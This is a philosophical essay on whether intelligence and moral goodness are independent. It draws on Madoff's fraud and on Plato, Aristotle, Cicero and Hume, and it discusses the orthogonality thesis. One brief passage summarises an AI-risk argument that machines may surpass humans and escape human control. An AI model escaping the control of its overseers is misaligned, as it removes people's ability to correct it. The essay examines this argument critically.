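# Whether intelligence and moral goodness are independent: arguments from Plato to the orthogonality thesis

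## What it would mean for intelligence and goodness to be independent

Whether intelligence and moral goodness are independent depends on how the ability to reason relates to what a person wants. On one view, anyone who reasons well enough will come to see what is good and want it, so wickedness is a kind of error. On the opposing view, reasoning only helps people get what they already want, and it is as useful to a swindler as to a nurse. Plato's characters argue about this question, and David Hume and Immanuel Kant took opposing positions on it. Since 2012 the debate has centered on the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal.

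In March 2009, Bernard Madoff, a New York broker and former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, pleaded guilty to the biggest investment fraud in Wall Street history, according to the Reuters report in Stabroek News' *Madoff pleads guilty jailed for 65 bln fraud* (2009). In the hearing transcript, which the U.S. Department of Justice publishes, he said he had told clients that he would buy shares in the largest American companies, move into government securities at well-chosen moments, and limit losses with option contracts. He made none of these investments. He put the money in a bank account, and when a client asked for profits or capital, he paid out of what that client or others had deposited. His clients received confirmations of trades that had never happened, and in May 2006 he lied under oath to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. By his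 own recollection the scheme began in the early 1990s, and it lasted until his arrest in December 2008.

That took skill, though perhaps less than the size of the fraud suggests. The SEC (2009) published a review of its examinations of his firm, which found that examiners had not obtained independent trading data to check the volumes he reported. He also misjudged his own position. He told the court that he had expected the scheme to end shortly and had expected to get himself and his clients out of it. In his prepared statement, reproduced in CBS News' *Full Text*, he claimed that throughout the fraud "I knew what I was doing was wrong, indeed criminal." A man awaiting sentence has reasons to sound contrite, so the statement is weak evidence of what he thought in 1995.

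Madoff's case shows at least that a person can use considerable planning ability to run a long and ruinous fraud. Whether it shows more depends on what he wanted, what effect reason can be expected to have on such aims, and what "independent" means.

### Ends, reason and motivation

An agent wants a final end for its own sake and an instrumental end as a means to something else. A woman who saves up for a car so that she can visit her mother wants the savings and the car instrumentally, and perhaps wants the visits for their own sake. Madoff's false statements were plainly instrumental. He said he had felt compelled to satisfy his clients' expectations "at any cost". That aim is not wicked in itself, and it too may have been a means to something further, such as money or standing. None of these ends need involve a wish to hurt people. But final ends can be bad because of what they leave out,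 and someone who gave enough weight to his clients' savings for their own sake would have stopped. "Bad final ends" therefore has to cover indifference as well as cruelty.

Instrumental reason is the ability to find effective means to ends that are already given. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way gives the example of a person who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing. Way adds that if the means to one of your ends would be wicked or crazy, you ought not to take it, however well it would work. A villain can therefore be good at finding means without having good reason to use them.

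*Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) broadly defines practical reason as the general human capacity to settle by reflection what one is to do. Kant makes the stronger claim that reason by itself can tell an agent what to do and move it to act, whatever it wants. Suppose a man has promised to help a neighbour carry boxes on Sunday morning, but he would rather sleep, he dislikes the neighbour, and no one else will ever hear of it. On the view philosophers call "Humean", if going would serve none of his desires, he violates no requirement of reason by staying in bed. On the "Kantian" view, the promise is reason enough to go, and recognising this can motivate him to go.

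Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) compares the claim that Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. Realists take both to report facts, and they hold that at least some moral claims are true. The entry treats independence from human thought as a further condition that only some accounts of realism include. Realism is one way to make sense of the idea that a villain is *mistaken* about his ends, but not the only way. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe Kantian constructivists, who deny that moral facts exist independently and derive the requirements of reason from what any agent commits itself to in willing anything at all.

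Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated, or has a reason, to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of a woman who thinks it right to keep a promise rather than help a stranger in need. She ordinarily feels some pull towards keeping it, and if she changes her mind about which is right, the pull shifts too. Internalists think this link is necessary, although most allow that other desires can outweigh the motivation and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it. Externalists think the link is contingent, even if it is reliable. Much of their argument concerns the amoralist, someone who seems to understand moral judgements fully but is unmoved by them. Internalists tend to reply that such a person either lacks the concepts or is insincere, like an unrepentant criminal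 who tells the judge he knows what he did was "wrong" because he hopes for a shorter sentence. Madoff's words in court can be read this way. Reasons internalism, despite its similar name, is a different doctrine, which ties the reasons a person *has* to that person's motivations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes it from any thesis about judgement.

Moral realism and moral internalism together link goodness to intelligence, provided that moral truths are knowable, but neither view is enough alone. If realism is right that there are moral truths, a clever person may learn them and not care. If internalism is right that sincere moral judgement always motivates, a clever person may still judge wrongly, or be motivated too weakly for it to matter. It is also unclear how strong the combined link is. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*,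 points out that even strict internalism leaves room for someone who writes excellent ethics papers and ignores them all; it only denies that this person is making genuine moral judgements. Philosophers also disagree about the premises. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41% did so for moral internalism, against 45% for externalism.

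### Four claims and how they relate

People who call intelligence and goodness independent may have any of four claims in mind, and they often slide from one to another.

1. The compatibility claim: high reasoning ability and bad final ends can belong to the same agent.
2. The amplification claim: reasoning ability makes bad ends more harmful, and the largest crimes need it.
3. The neutrality claim: reasoning alone neither supplies final ends nor rules any out.
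4. The no-tendency claim: greater reasoning ability does not make good final ends more likely.

If reasoning is neutral, in that it rules out no final end, then it is compatible with bad ends. More reasoning of the same kind wouldn't change this, so an agent could in principle reason superbly and want something vile. "In principle" means only that nothing in the nature of reasoning forbids the combination. Some quirk of human brains might still prevent it in people, though Bernard Madoff's long-running fraud suggests that it doesn't.

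The reverse does not follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) illustrates this with a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war and knows that intending to press a certain button is both necessary and sufficient for it. Intending to press it would make his attitudes coherent. He ought to form that intention if what he has reason to do depends on his own strongest desires. But if it depends on what is valuable independently of his desires, he presumably ought not to, even though the means fits his end.

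A rationalist, who holds that reason can assess final ends as well as means, can therefore accept that Madoff reasoned well about his clients and his paperwork. The rationalist can still say that he made a mistake of reason about what was worth pursuing, like an accountant who adds correctly from a wrong opening balance. Or perhaps Madoff saw what he ought to do and failed to do it. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a person who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that they should go back to their conference paper. They note that if this sort of irrationality is possible, then practical reason, like other capacities, does not always succeed. Taken at face value, Madoff's statement fits a failure to act on his judgment better than a mistake about what was worth pursuing.

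This reply commits the rationalist to the strong claim that no *fully* rational agent could have Madoff's ends. But that claim is about perfect reasoners, and we have no examples of one. Rationalists and their opponents could therefore agree about every swindler who ever lived and still disagree about neutrality. Examples of clever villains, however many, support only compatibility, and a case for neutrality needs an argument about what reasoning is.

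Both camps can also accept amplification, since a Kantian can say that a mistaken end does more damage when a competent person pursues it. Amplification presupposes compatibility, because if no able reasoner had bad ends, there would be nothing to amplify. But compatibility does not imply amplification, since clever wrongdoers might do no more harm than stupid ones if cleverness made them cautious. Madoff's case fits amplification, in that a less able man would probably have produced account statements that gave him away sooner, but the regulator's failure to check his trades also increased the damage. One large crime by one able man cannot establish the stronger claim that the largest crimes *need* reasoning ability. Amplification also has no bearing on how common bad ends are, and the same skill increases the effect of good ones.

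The no-tendency claim is about frequencies. In symbols, it is the claim that

P(good final ends | greater reasoning ability) ≤ P(good final ends | less reasoning ability),

and the inequality means nothing until someone names a population. It might hold among adult humans and fail among the machines that some training method produces, or the reverse. One fraudster is no evidence either way.

Even if reasoning favours no ends, and so has no logical connection to goodness, intelligence and goodness could still tend to occur together because something else might produce both. Patient parents may raise children who are both kinder and better at thinking. Evolution could do the same on a larger scale if life in cooperative groups favoured both cleverness and concern for others, and so could people who train a machine for both ability and good conduct. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's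 hypothesis that learning moral values and learning to respond to ordinary facts depend on each other. Dung observes that if Railton is right, a very intelligent agent is unlikely to have bad ends, but it still could.

The no-tendency claim does not imply neutrality either. Perhaps bad ends are contrary to reason, and clever people see this a little better than others do but are also better at inventing excuses. The two effects might cancel out. A study that found no correlation between ability and decency would therefore support the no-tendency claim without counting against the rationalist.

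### Three things people call "intelligence"

The four claims are about reasoning ability, but most participants in the dispute use the looser word "intelligence", which has at least three meanings.

One sense of intelligence is skill at finding means to an end. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter distilled it from more than seventy other definitions. It measures how well an agent achieves goals, regardless of what those goals are.

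Intelligence can also mean general understanding, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask what the problem really is. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out which goals matter now and may give up a battle to win the war. The general still takes winning the war as given, so the comparison is of limited help with final ends. Their other example comes closer to questioning a final end. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that crushing the opponent is not the point of the game, and let the child win. But she may only be weighing the game against the child's enjoyment, which she already cares about. Müller and Cannon think it arbitrary to suppose that a mind could widen its view this far but not reconsider its most basic goals. Dung replies that being able to reconsider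 a goal does not give anyone a motive to change it.

The third is wisdom, in the sense that includes knowing what matters and, as most people use the word, living accordingly. Someone who could never understand an option contract might be very wise and have known at once not to touch the clients' money.

Choosing one of these meanings can settle the question by definition. If "intelligence" means skill in finding means to any goal, then it trivially favours no goal. If it means wisdom, then an intelligent villain is a contradiction in terms, and Madoff counts as cunning rather than intelligent. Because these conclusions follow from the definitions alone, they don't tell us what a very able person is likely to want. Replacing the word with a fuller description avoids this problem. That skill in reaching goals does not determine which goals one has is hard to deny, but people can disagree about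 whether someone could understand everything about a fraud, including what it does to the victims and why people condemn it, and want to go on with it.

Arguments that change the meaning of "intelligence" halfway are more troublesome. Müller and Cannon argue that a well-known argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence does this. One premise is that machines may surpass humans and escape their control, which in their view requires intelligence in the sense of general understanding. The other is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which they think is plausible only if intelligence means skill at finding means to an end. If they are right about the two meanings, the conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true.

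## Plato, Aristotle and Cicero on clever wrongdoers

Socrates, Plato's teacher and the main speaker in most of his dialogues, holds that nobody does wrong willingly. If he is right, a swindler who fully understood his own fraud would stop, and Madoff was wrong or insincere when he said he had known all along that his was criminal. Plato later described clever villains who are hard to reconcile with this view. Aristotle and the Stoics tried to explain such people while still holding that wisdom and goodness are linked.

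### Why nobody does wrong willingly

In Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates debates Protagoras, a sophist (a paid teacher). Socrates says most people think of knowledge as a slave that passion, pleasure or fear can drag about. They believe that a man often knows what is best and could do it, but does something else because he is "overcome by pleasure". Socrates argues that this belief makes no sense once they admit what they mean by "good".

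1. Pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and pain the only thing bad in itself. People call heavy drinking bad because it brings disease and poverty later, and surgery good because it brings health, and they can't name any other standard.
2. Two courses of action therefore differ in value only in how much pleasure and pain they bring, whether soon or late.
3. So a man "overcome by pleasure" accepts a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good.
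4. Nobody who knows or believes that a better course is open to him takes the worse one.
5. The man must therefore have misjudged the amounts. Near pleasures look bigger than distant pains, just as near objects look bigger than distant ones.
6. Misjudging the amounts is ignorance, and an art of measurement would cure it.
7. So nobody willingly goes after what he thinks is bad.

Suppose an evening's drinking brings 3 units of pleasure and 8 units of pain the next day. On this account, a man who drinks anyway must have judged the pain to be less than 3 units.

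The opening premise has drawn most of the suspicion. Protagoras at first resists it, saying that some pleasant things are not good, and Wilburn (2016), in *Plato's Protagoras the Hedonist*, calls Socrates' use of it "noteworthy and puzzling". But the argument would work with any single scale of value. Step 4 matters more. The claim that the good overcame a man and made him do evil may be true even though it sounds ridiculous. Perhaps the drinker sees the 8 clearly, but something other than his estimate moves him to drink. Socrates rules this out by saying that it is not in human nature to prefer what one thinks bad, and his listeners simply agree.

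In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning pleasure. Someone who wants a bad thing either thinks it is good or knows it is bad. If he thinks it is good, he really wants something good. If he knows it is bad, he knows it will harm him, and harm makes people miserable. Nobody wants to be miserable, so nobody knowingly wants bad things.

Neither argument yet covers a swindler, because the drinker hurts himself, whereas Madoff hurt his clients. To cover Madoff, Socrates needs a further premise, that doing wrong is always worse for the wrongdoer than doing right. He gets it with little argument. In the *Protagoras* everyone agrees that actions aimed at a pleasant life are honourable, and that honourable actions are good and useful. In the *Meno*, "bad" comes to mean "bad for whoever gets it". A vicious reasoner would falsify Socrates' further premise if he judged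 correctly that a crime would benefit him and that the harm would fall on others. Plato saw the gap, and in much of the *Republic* he tries to prove that injustice ruins the unjust man. A person who knowingly chose his own misery would also refute Socrates, by falsifying the premise that nobody wants to be miserable.

Socrates tells Meno that everyone desires the good, so that in this respect "one man is no better than another". Oddly, it follows on his view that nobody has bad final ends for reason to correct. People use reason to compare amounts, in pursuit of a goal that human nature has already supplied. This is close to instrumental reasoning, so someone could accept the whole argument and still think that reasoning alone gives no grounds for preferring any final end.

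### If justice is a skill

In Plato's *Hippias Minor* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1926), Socrates draws an awkward conclusion from the idea that virtue is a kind of knowledge. The sophist Hippias maintains that Homer made Achilles truthful and Odysseus a liar. Under questioning, he says that liars are capable, intelligent people who know what they are doing, and that this is why they do harm. Socrates asks him who could lie best about three times seven hundred. An ignorant man who wanted to lie might give the right answer, 2,100, by accident, while Hippias, who is good at arithmetic, could give a wrong answer every time. So the best liar about numbers is also the person best able to tell the truth about them.

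Socrates finds the same pattern elsewhere. A runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who can't help it. A doctor who harms patients deliberately knows more medicine than one who does it by mistake. If justice, too, is a power of the soul or a kind of knowledge, then the better soul is the one that does wrong on purpose, and the person who does so, "if there be such a man", is the good man. Hippias can't accept this conclusion, and Socrates says he can't either, though he doesn't see how to avoid it.

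One way to make the conclusion harmless is to stress the phrase "if there be such a man", since no one fits the description if nobody does wrong willingly. Stefou, in *Does the Good Man Do Injustice Voluntarily?*, defends the dialogue on the related ground that the just man refuses to do injustice because he doesn't want to. That seems right about just men, but it makes justice depend on a wish, and skills don't include wishes. If justice were only a skill, it would no more make a person want to be fair than arithmetic makes Hippias want to give the right answer, 2,100.

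Aristotle rejected the comparison. In the *Metaphysics* he calls the argument misleading, because a man who "limps" on purpose is only imitating a limp, and a man who really lamed himself on purpose would be worse than one who went lame by accident. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he adds that deliberate mistakes are preferable to accidental ones in a craft, but not in practical wisdom or the virtues. This is a good account of how we judge people, but Aristotle thereby concedes that being just requires more than ability.

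### Sharp-sighted rogues

In Plato's *Republic*, which Paul Shorey translated in the 1930s, Socrates himself makes a similar concession. He has just compared uneducated people to prisoners in a cave who take shadows for real things. Some teachers, he says, claim to put knowledge into a soul, like putting sight into blind eyes. He thinks the soul can already see but is looking the wrong way. He says a person can turn towards the good only with the entire soul, like an eye that can turn from darkness to light only with the whole body.

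In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that the other virtues can come from habit and practice, but that the power of thought never fades and is useful or harmful depending on what it is directed toward. His evidence is the existence of "bad, but smart men". Such a man has a little soul that is quick to see whatever interests it, and "the sharper its sight the more mischief it accomplishes". In Benjamin Jowett's translation, he is a "clever rogue".

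This is the amplification claim. Earlier, in book VI, Socrates goes further and says that great crimes come from vigorous natures spoiled by a bad upbringing, and that a weak nature never does anything great, good or bad. He adds that even the nature best suited to philosophy will turn out the opposite of excellent if it grows up in the wrong surroundings, unless a god rescues it.

Plato still holds that nobody does wrong willingly, and he repeats the thesis in the *Timaeus*, where people become bad through "an ill disposition of the body and bad education". He can also accept that some wrongdoers are clever, because he now distinguishes having a sharp mind from seeing what is good. The rogue sees clearly how to get money or office but has never looked at anything better, so his wickedness is still ignorance, though becoming cleverer wouldn't cure it.

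For Plato, moral education has to start in childhood. Socrates says that clever wrongdoers would have seen higher things just as keenly if they had been freed early enough from the "leaden weights" of gluttony and similar pleasures. Students later take up subjects that lead the mind away from visible things, beginning with arithmetic. Shorey remarks in a note that Plato thought people could be drilled into ordinary morality but their intelligence was fixed, whereas Schopenhauer thought the moral will could not change.

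Other people must apply this remedy, because the rogue thinks everything is going well and sees no reason to turn round. Socrates gives no example of a rogue who did turn. He says what the same mind would have seen after a different childhood, and Glaucon, his companion in the discussion, answers only that this is likely. Socrates also does not rely on the sight of the good alone to make people useful to others. Philosophers who have seen it would rather stay where they are, so the city must compel them to come back down and govern. He expects them to obey because they are just and the command is just.

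### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same thing. Virtue makes the choice right, and we use another faculty to work out how to carry it out.

In book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, translated under the title *The Intellectual Virtues*, Aristotle considers whether wisdom is useless. He asks why we need to know what is just and noble if this knowledge no more makes us act well than knowing about health makes us healthy. Part of his reply is that wisdom and virtue require each other. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise like "since the best end is such and such", and only a good person sees that premise correctly, because wickedness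 distorts our view of it. So nobody can be practically wise without being good. For example, suppose a generous woman and a miser both learn that her brother is in debt. Both may calculate perfectly, but she sees someone to help, while the miser sees a chance to lend at high interest.

Aristotle argues in chapter 13 that virtue also needs wisdom. He compares a person who has naturally good impulses but no understanding to a powerful man who can't see and falls harder because of his strength. He says Socrates was right that there is no virtue without practical wisdom, but wrong to think that the virtues are just forms of it.

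Aristotle's distinction between cleverness and practical wisdom may rename the problem of the clever rogue without solving it. If "practical wisdom" just means cleverness plus good ends, denying it to the rogue takes away none of his abilities. In his account of cleverness, Aristotle already accepts that a very able mind can pursue something vile.

Aristotle's distinction between cleverness and practical wisdom would be purely verbal without his claim that vice makes people see wrongly. On this view the rogue has missed a truth, so we are doing more than disapproving of him. But to test the claim we would need to find something he fails to see, and describe it without already calling him bad. Madoff could presumably have said quite accurately what his clients stood to lose, but Aristotle might reply that people can state a fact without grasping it. In book VII of the Nicomachean Ethics he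 compares people in the grip of passion to drunk men reciting the verses of Empedocles. That comparison suits a man who loses his temper better than one who produces false statements for well over a decade. And if doing wrong proves that someone didn't really see, no rogue could count as evidence against the theory.

The distinction solves part of the problem by giving rationalists a definite claim to defend, namely that the clever rogue lacks knowledge, but it doesn't show that the claim is true. Aristotle also thinks that good ends depend on upbringing and habit, so someone without good ends can't acquire them just by becoming cleverer. Commentators disagree about how much Aristotle thinks reason contributes to setting ends.

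Aristotle had no doubt that clever wrongdoers are dangerous. In book VII of the *Ethics* he says that a bad man will do ten thousand times as much harm as a beast. In the *Politics*, man is the best of animals when perfected and the worst when "separated from law and justice", since "armed injustice is the more dangerous". Translators differ on what the weapons are. In Jowett's version, man is born with arms meant to be used by intelligence and virtue, but he may use them for the worst ends. In Bolland's 1877 translation, quoted on the site WIST, the weapons are practical wisdom and moral excellence themselves. Bolland's reading would let people use wisdom for wicked purposes, which the *Ethics* says is impossible. Jowett's fits the *Ethics* better, especially if the weapons are abilities like speech and cleverness.

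### Cotta's case against the gift of reason

Cicero, the Roman statesman, wrote *On the Nature of the Gods* in 45 BC as a debate between three schools of philosophy. Balbus speaks for the Stoics, who held that the gods care for human beings and gave them reason as a special gift. Cotta, a priest and a follower of the sceptical Academy, replies in book III. Part of his speech is missing from the manuscripts, and the text resumes at section 65 with lines from a tragedy about Medea by the poet Ennius.

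Medea pleads sweetly with someone she hates because it will help her take revenge. Earlier, while fleeing her father, she had killed her brother and scattered the pieces of his body so that their father would lose time gathering them. Cotta remarks that she lacked neither wickedness nor reason. Atreus, in a play by Accius, carefully considers how to do his brother Thyestes a greater evil than any before, and prepares a feast of Thyestes' own children. Cotta then turns from the stage to forgery, poisoning and embezzlement cases in the Roman courts, and says that every one of these crimes took planning. He argues that few people use reason to act well, and they do so seldom, while most use it to act badly all the time. A doctor who knows that wine helps a few patients and kills most of them had better not prescribe it, and Cotta suggests that the gods might likewise have been kinder to give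 us no reason at all.

Cotta mentions the defence that a gift can be a kindness even if the recipient misuses it. A father who leaves money to a wasteful son, for example, has still done him good. Cotta replies that the father didn't know what his son would do, but a god would have known. He says the gods should have given us a kind of reason that excluded vice.

Cotta's speech is uneven evidence about human beings. Medea and Atreus are fictional, and they show what audiences found believable. The court cases are better evidence that planning serves crime, but they don't establish that it serves crime more often than good, since courts rarely hear about people who used their intelligence for good. Cotta is also arguing against divine providence, so he doesn't ask whether reason could rule out a goal. We can't assume that Cicero agreed with him, because Cicero says in the last lines of the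 work that Balbus's case seemed to him closer to the truth.

The Stoics could answer that only right reason deserves to be called reason. In the *Tusculan Disputations*, Cicero reports their view that virtue can be defined most briefly as right reason, and that passions are movements of the mind opposed to it. On this view, Medea was cunning, but her reason had gone wrong. The later Stoic Epictetus says she mistakenly thought that revenge on her husband would profit her more than keeping her children alive. He says she would not have killed them if anyone had clearly shown her the mistake.

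This is the Socratic argument again, and it faces the same difficulty. In the lines Cotta quotes, Ennius's Medea expects ruin for her enemy and grief and exile for herself, and she goes ahead anyway. She may have weighed these outcomes badly. But she may also want his ruin more than her own happiness, in which case pointing out her misery would tell her nothing new.

The reply also weakens the Stoics' case against Cotta. They thought truly wise people were extremely rare, so by their own standard almost nobody has right reason. They must therefore either accept that the gods gave reason to hardly anyone or count ordinary reasoning as well, in which case Medea had it. Cotta anticipates the reply and says that gods who gave good reason to so few can hardly have been looking after mankind.

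### Which of the four claims each author accepts

| | Compatibility | Amplification | Neutrality | No tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates in the *Protagoras* and *Meno* | Rejects it, because everyone wants the good | Does not discuss it | Leaves it open | Gives everyone the same final end, but expects better measurement to improve conduct |
| Plato in the *Republic* | Accepts it for sharp minds | Accepts it, including the part about great crimes | Rejects it for a mind that has seen the good | Accepts it for sharpness alone, but not for the right education |
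| Aristotle | Accepts it for cleverness | Accepts that ability makes injustice more harmful | Accepts it for cleverness, rejects it for practical wisdom | Makes no claim about how often the clever are good |
| Cotta | Accepts it | Accepts it | Does not argue for it | Goes further, and says people mostly use reason for bad ends |
| The Stoics | Reject it for right reason | Can accept it for cunning | Reject it for right reason | Reject it for right reason |

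Plato, Aristotle and the Stoics all deny that reason is morally neutral, because they take it to include more than skill at finding means. Plato adds an understanding of the good, Aristotle adds a correct grasp of the best end, and the Stoics identify reason in the full sense with virtue. None of them argues that skill at finding means would by itself stop anyone from wanting what Atreus wanted.

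## Hume and Kant on whether reason can set ends

David Hume reduced reason to skill at finding means, rejecting everything that Plato, Aristotle and the Stoics had added to it. In the section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) called *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he complains that most moral philosophy treats virtue as the victory of reason over passion. He sets out to prove that reason alone can never move the will or oppose a passion. Immanuel Kant, writing in the 1780s and 1790s, held that reason can do both. Both men accepted that clever villains exist, but they disagreed about what is wrong with them.

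### Why reason cannot oppose a passion

Hume uses "passion" to mean any desire, aversion or emotion, including mild ones. He uses "reason" to mean the ability to discover truths about relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and about matters of fact, above all which causes have which effects. He examines each kind of truth in turn to see whether anything in it could make a person act.

A merchant who wants to pay a debt adds up what he owes to find out how much money will settle it. The total by itself doesn't make him do anything. Mathematics therefore affects what we do only through our beliefs about causes and effects.

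Beliefs about causes and effects also can't motivate us on their own. They only show us how to satisfy a desire. When we expect pleasure or pain from something, we feel drawn to it or repelled by it, and the feeling spreads to whatever we think will cause it. A man who hates his toothache and learns that a dentist can stop it will want to see the dentist. If he didn't mind the pain, the same knowledge wouldn't make him want to go.

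Hume then argues that only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse. If reason can't produce an impulse, it can't produce a contrary one. So when a man seems to master his anger by reasoning, something other than reason must be holding it back. This is what Hume means when he calls reason "the slave of the passions".

Hume's second argument starts from truth and falsehood. A belief can be false because it represents the world, and the world may be otherwise. Hume says a passion represents nothing. When he is angry, he no more refers to some other object than when he is thirsty, or more than five feet tall. So a passion can't be false, and reason has nothing to correct. Hume overstates the point, since anger is normally directed at somebody, but his argument works without that claim. Madoff's wish to satisfy his clients was about his clients, yet no fact could make the wish false in the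 way that facts made his account statements false.

Hume allows us to call a passion unreasonable in two cases. It may rest on a false belief, like fear of something that doesn't exist, or it may lead us to choose means that won't work. In both cases the mistake is in the judgement. A man who longs for a fruit stops longing for it once someone convinces him that it tastes foul. Without such a mistake, reason can neither justify nor condemn the passion. In Hume's famous example, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

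Hume adds two examples that people quote less often. He says it is not contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, which puts extreme self-sacrifice, like extreme selfishness, beyond rational criticism. He also says it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good. This directly contradicts Socrates, because it means that a drinker who foresees 8 units of pain after 3 units of pleasure, and drinks anyway, need not have misjudged anything. Hume says a small good can produce a stronger desire than a great one, just as a one-pound weight can lift a hundred pounds if it is well placed.

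In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his 1751 book, Hume applies the same view to final ends. If we ask a man why he exercises, he says he wants to stay healthy. If we ask why he wants health, he says sickness is painful. If we then ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason and doesn't need one. Reasons of this sort have to stop somewhere, and Hume thinks they stop at something people simply like or dislike.

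Most people would still say that they have sometimes resisted a temptation by thinking. Hume attributes this to calm passions. Benevolence, love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for what is good can all move us without noticeable disturbance, and because reasoning feels equally quiet, we mistake these passions for reason. What we call strength of mind is, for Hume, calm passions prevailing over violent ones. He repeats the point in his *Dissertation on the Passions*. His account describes well a parent who gets up at three in the morning for a crying child, but it is hard to test. Whenever someone says that reason moved her, Hume can answer that a calm passion did, and on his account she couldn't feel the difference.

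The American philosopher Thomas Nagel raised a strong objection in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He accepts that anyone who acts on purpose wants, in some sense, to do what she is doing. But some desires, like thirst, come over us, while we arrive at others by thinking. Suppose a woman who has just eaten buys food because she will be hungry tomorrow. She wants to buy it, but perhaps only because she sees that tomorrow's hunger is a reason to. In that case her reasoning produced the desire, and we can't assume that the reasoning had to start from another desire.

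A Humean can reply that the reasoning worked on her only because she already cared about her own future. Someone who didn't care could know about tomorrow's hunger and still leave the shop empty-handed without getting any facts wrong. Nagel would say that this person had missed a reason. The observation that action always involves desire doesn't help either side here. Hume's case depends on his assumption that reason cannot discover reasons for acting. He offers some support for that assumption when he turns to morals.

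### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

Hume argues in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* that reason alone can't tell us what is right and wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls his main argument the "Influence Argument". According to this argument, moral distinctions can influence what people do and reason alone cannot, so moral distinctions do not come from reason alone.

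Hume supports his opening premise with the common experience that people often do things because they think it their duty, and hold back because they think an act unjust. But externalists can accept this. On their view, reason could supply the opinion and a separate desire to do right could supply the motivation, just as in the case of the dentist. Hume needs internalism to reach his conclusion, and common experience doesn't establish it.

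Hume also challenges his opponents to point to the fact that makes a murder vicious. However you examine the murder, he says, you find passions, motives, choices and thoughts. You find the vice only when you look inside yourself and notice your own disapproval. He argues that the vice can't be a relation between the parties either. If an oak drops a seed and the sapling grows until it overtops and kills its parent, the sapling stands to the oak as a parricide stands to his father, but nobody blames the sapling. To the objection that trees have no will, Hume replies that the will is only the cause of the killing and the relations stay the same. This reply is too quick, because the rationalist can say that the relevant relation is between what the killer knew and what he chose, and trees neither know nor choose anything.

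A less famous argument in the same section bears more directly on intelligence. Hume grants, for the sake of argument, that eternal standards of right and wrong exist and that any rational being could discover them. He replies that "'tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." His opponents would still have to prove that knowing these standards moves every rational mind, however much those minds differ in other respects. But we learn what causes what only from experience, and we have no experience of rational minds in general. This argument is compatible with moral realism and doesn't rely on the claim that reason is inert. It shows only that nobody can prove in advance a link between knowing what is right and wanting to do it, so there might still be one.

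The section ends with the is-ought passage, which readers often confuse with the arguments before it. Hume says that writers on morals start with what *is* the case, about God or human affairs, and then suddenly switch to what *ought* to be the case. Since "ought" expresses something new, they should explain how it can follow from statements that are entirely different from it. This complaint is about inference, whereas the argument about passions is about motives, and one can accept either without the other. Someone who thinks we know directly by reason that fraud is wrong, without deducing it from anything, can agree with Hume about "is" and "ought" and still think that reason motivates us. Someone else might define "ought" in terms of human welfare, so that it follows from facts, and admit that a listener who doesn't care about welfare will accept the conclusion and do nothing about it.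 The is-ought passage therefore can't establish the neutrality claim on its own.

### Sympathy and the sensible knave

Hume thinks that reason rules out no final end, but that few people want the world destroyed because human beings share a nature that includes concern for others. In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751, the "second *Enquiry*"), he asks whether a man out walking would tread on a stranger's gouty toes as willingly as on the pavement, and he thinks nobody would. He doubts that anyone has ever felt absolute, unprovoked malice, and he suggests that even the emperor Nero's cruelty may have come from constant fear and resentment.

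In *Conclusion*, the last section of the same book, Hume asks us to grant only that human nature contains "some particle of the dove" alongside the wolf and the serpent. This benevolence may be too weak to move a finger, but when everything else is equal, it will make us prefer what helps mankind to what harms it. In a fraud, everything else is seldom equal, because the fraudster stands to gain. Madoff presumably had no quarrel with his clients, but he defrauded them anyway.

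On Hume's account, we need reason to find out which actions are useful to society. This can be hard in matters of justice, where a single just act may do harm and the benefit comes from everyone's keeping the rule. Hume also thinks that we feel less sympathy for distant people, much as distant things look smaller, and that judgement corrects for both. Socrates recommends the same correction in the *Protagoras* for a person's own pleasures and pains. Hume adds that our feelings don't entirely follow the correction. If he is right, better reasoning should improve the conduct only of creatures who already care about one another. He could therefore accept the neutrality claim and still hold that greater reasoning ability helps make human beings better.

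Hume wants to show that virtue is in each person's own interest. He finds this easy for temperance and good manners but harder for justice, where his most difficult opponent is a "sensible knave" who notices that society can survive an occasional act of dishonesty. The knave agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, and he follows that rule but takes advantage of the exceptions.

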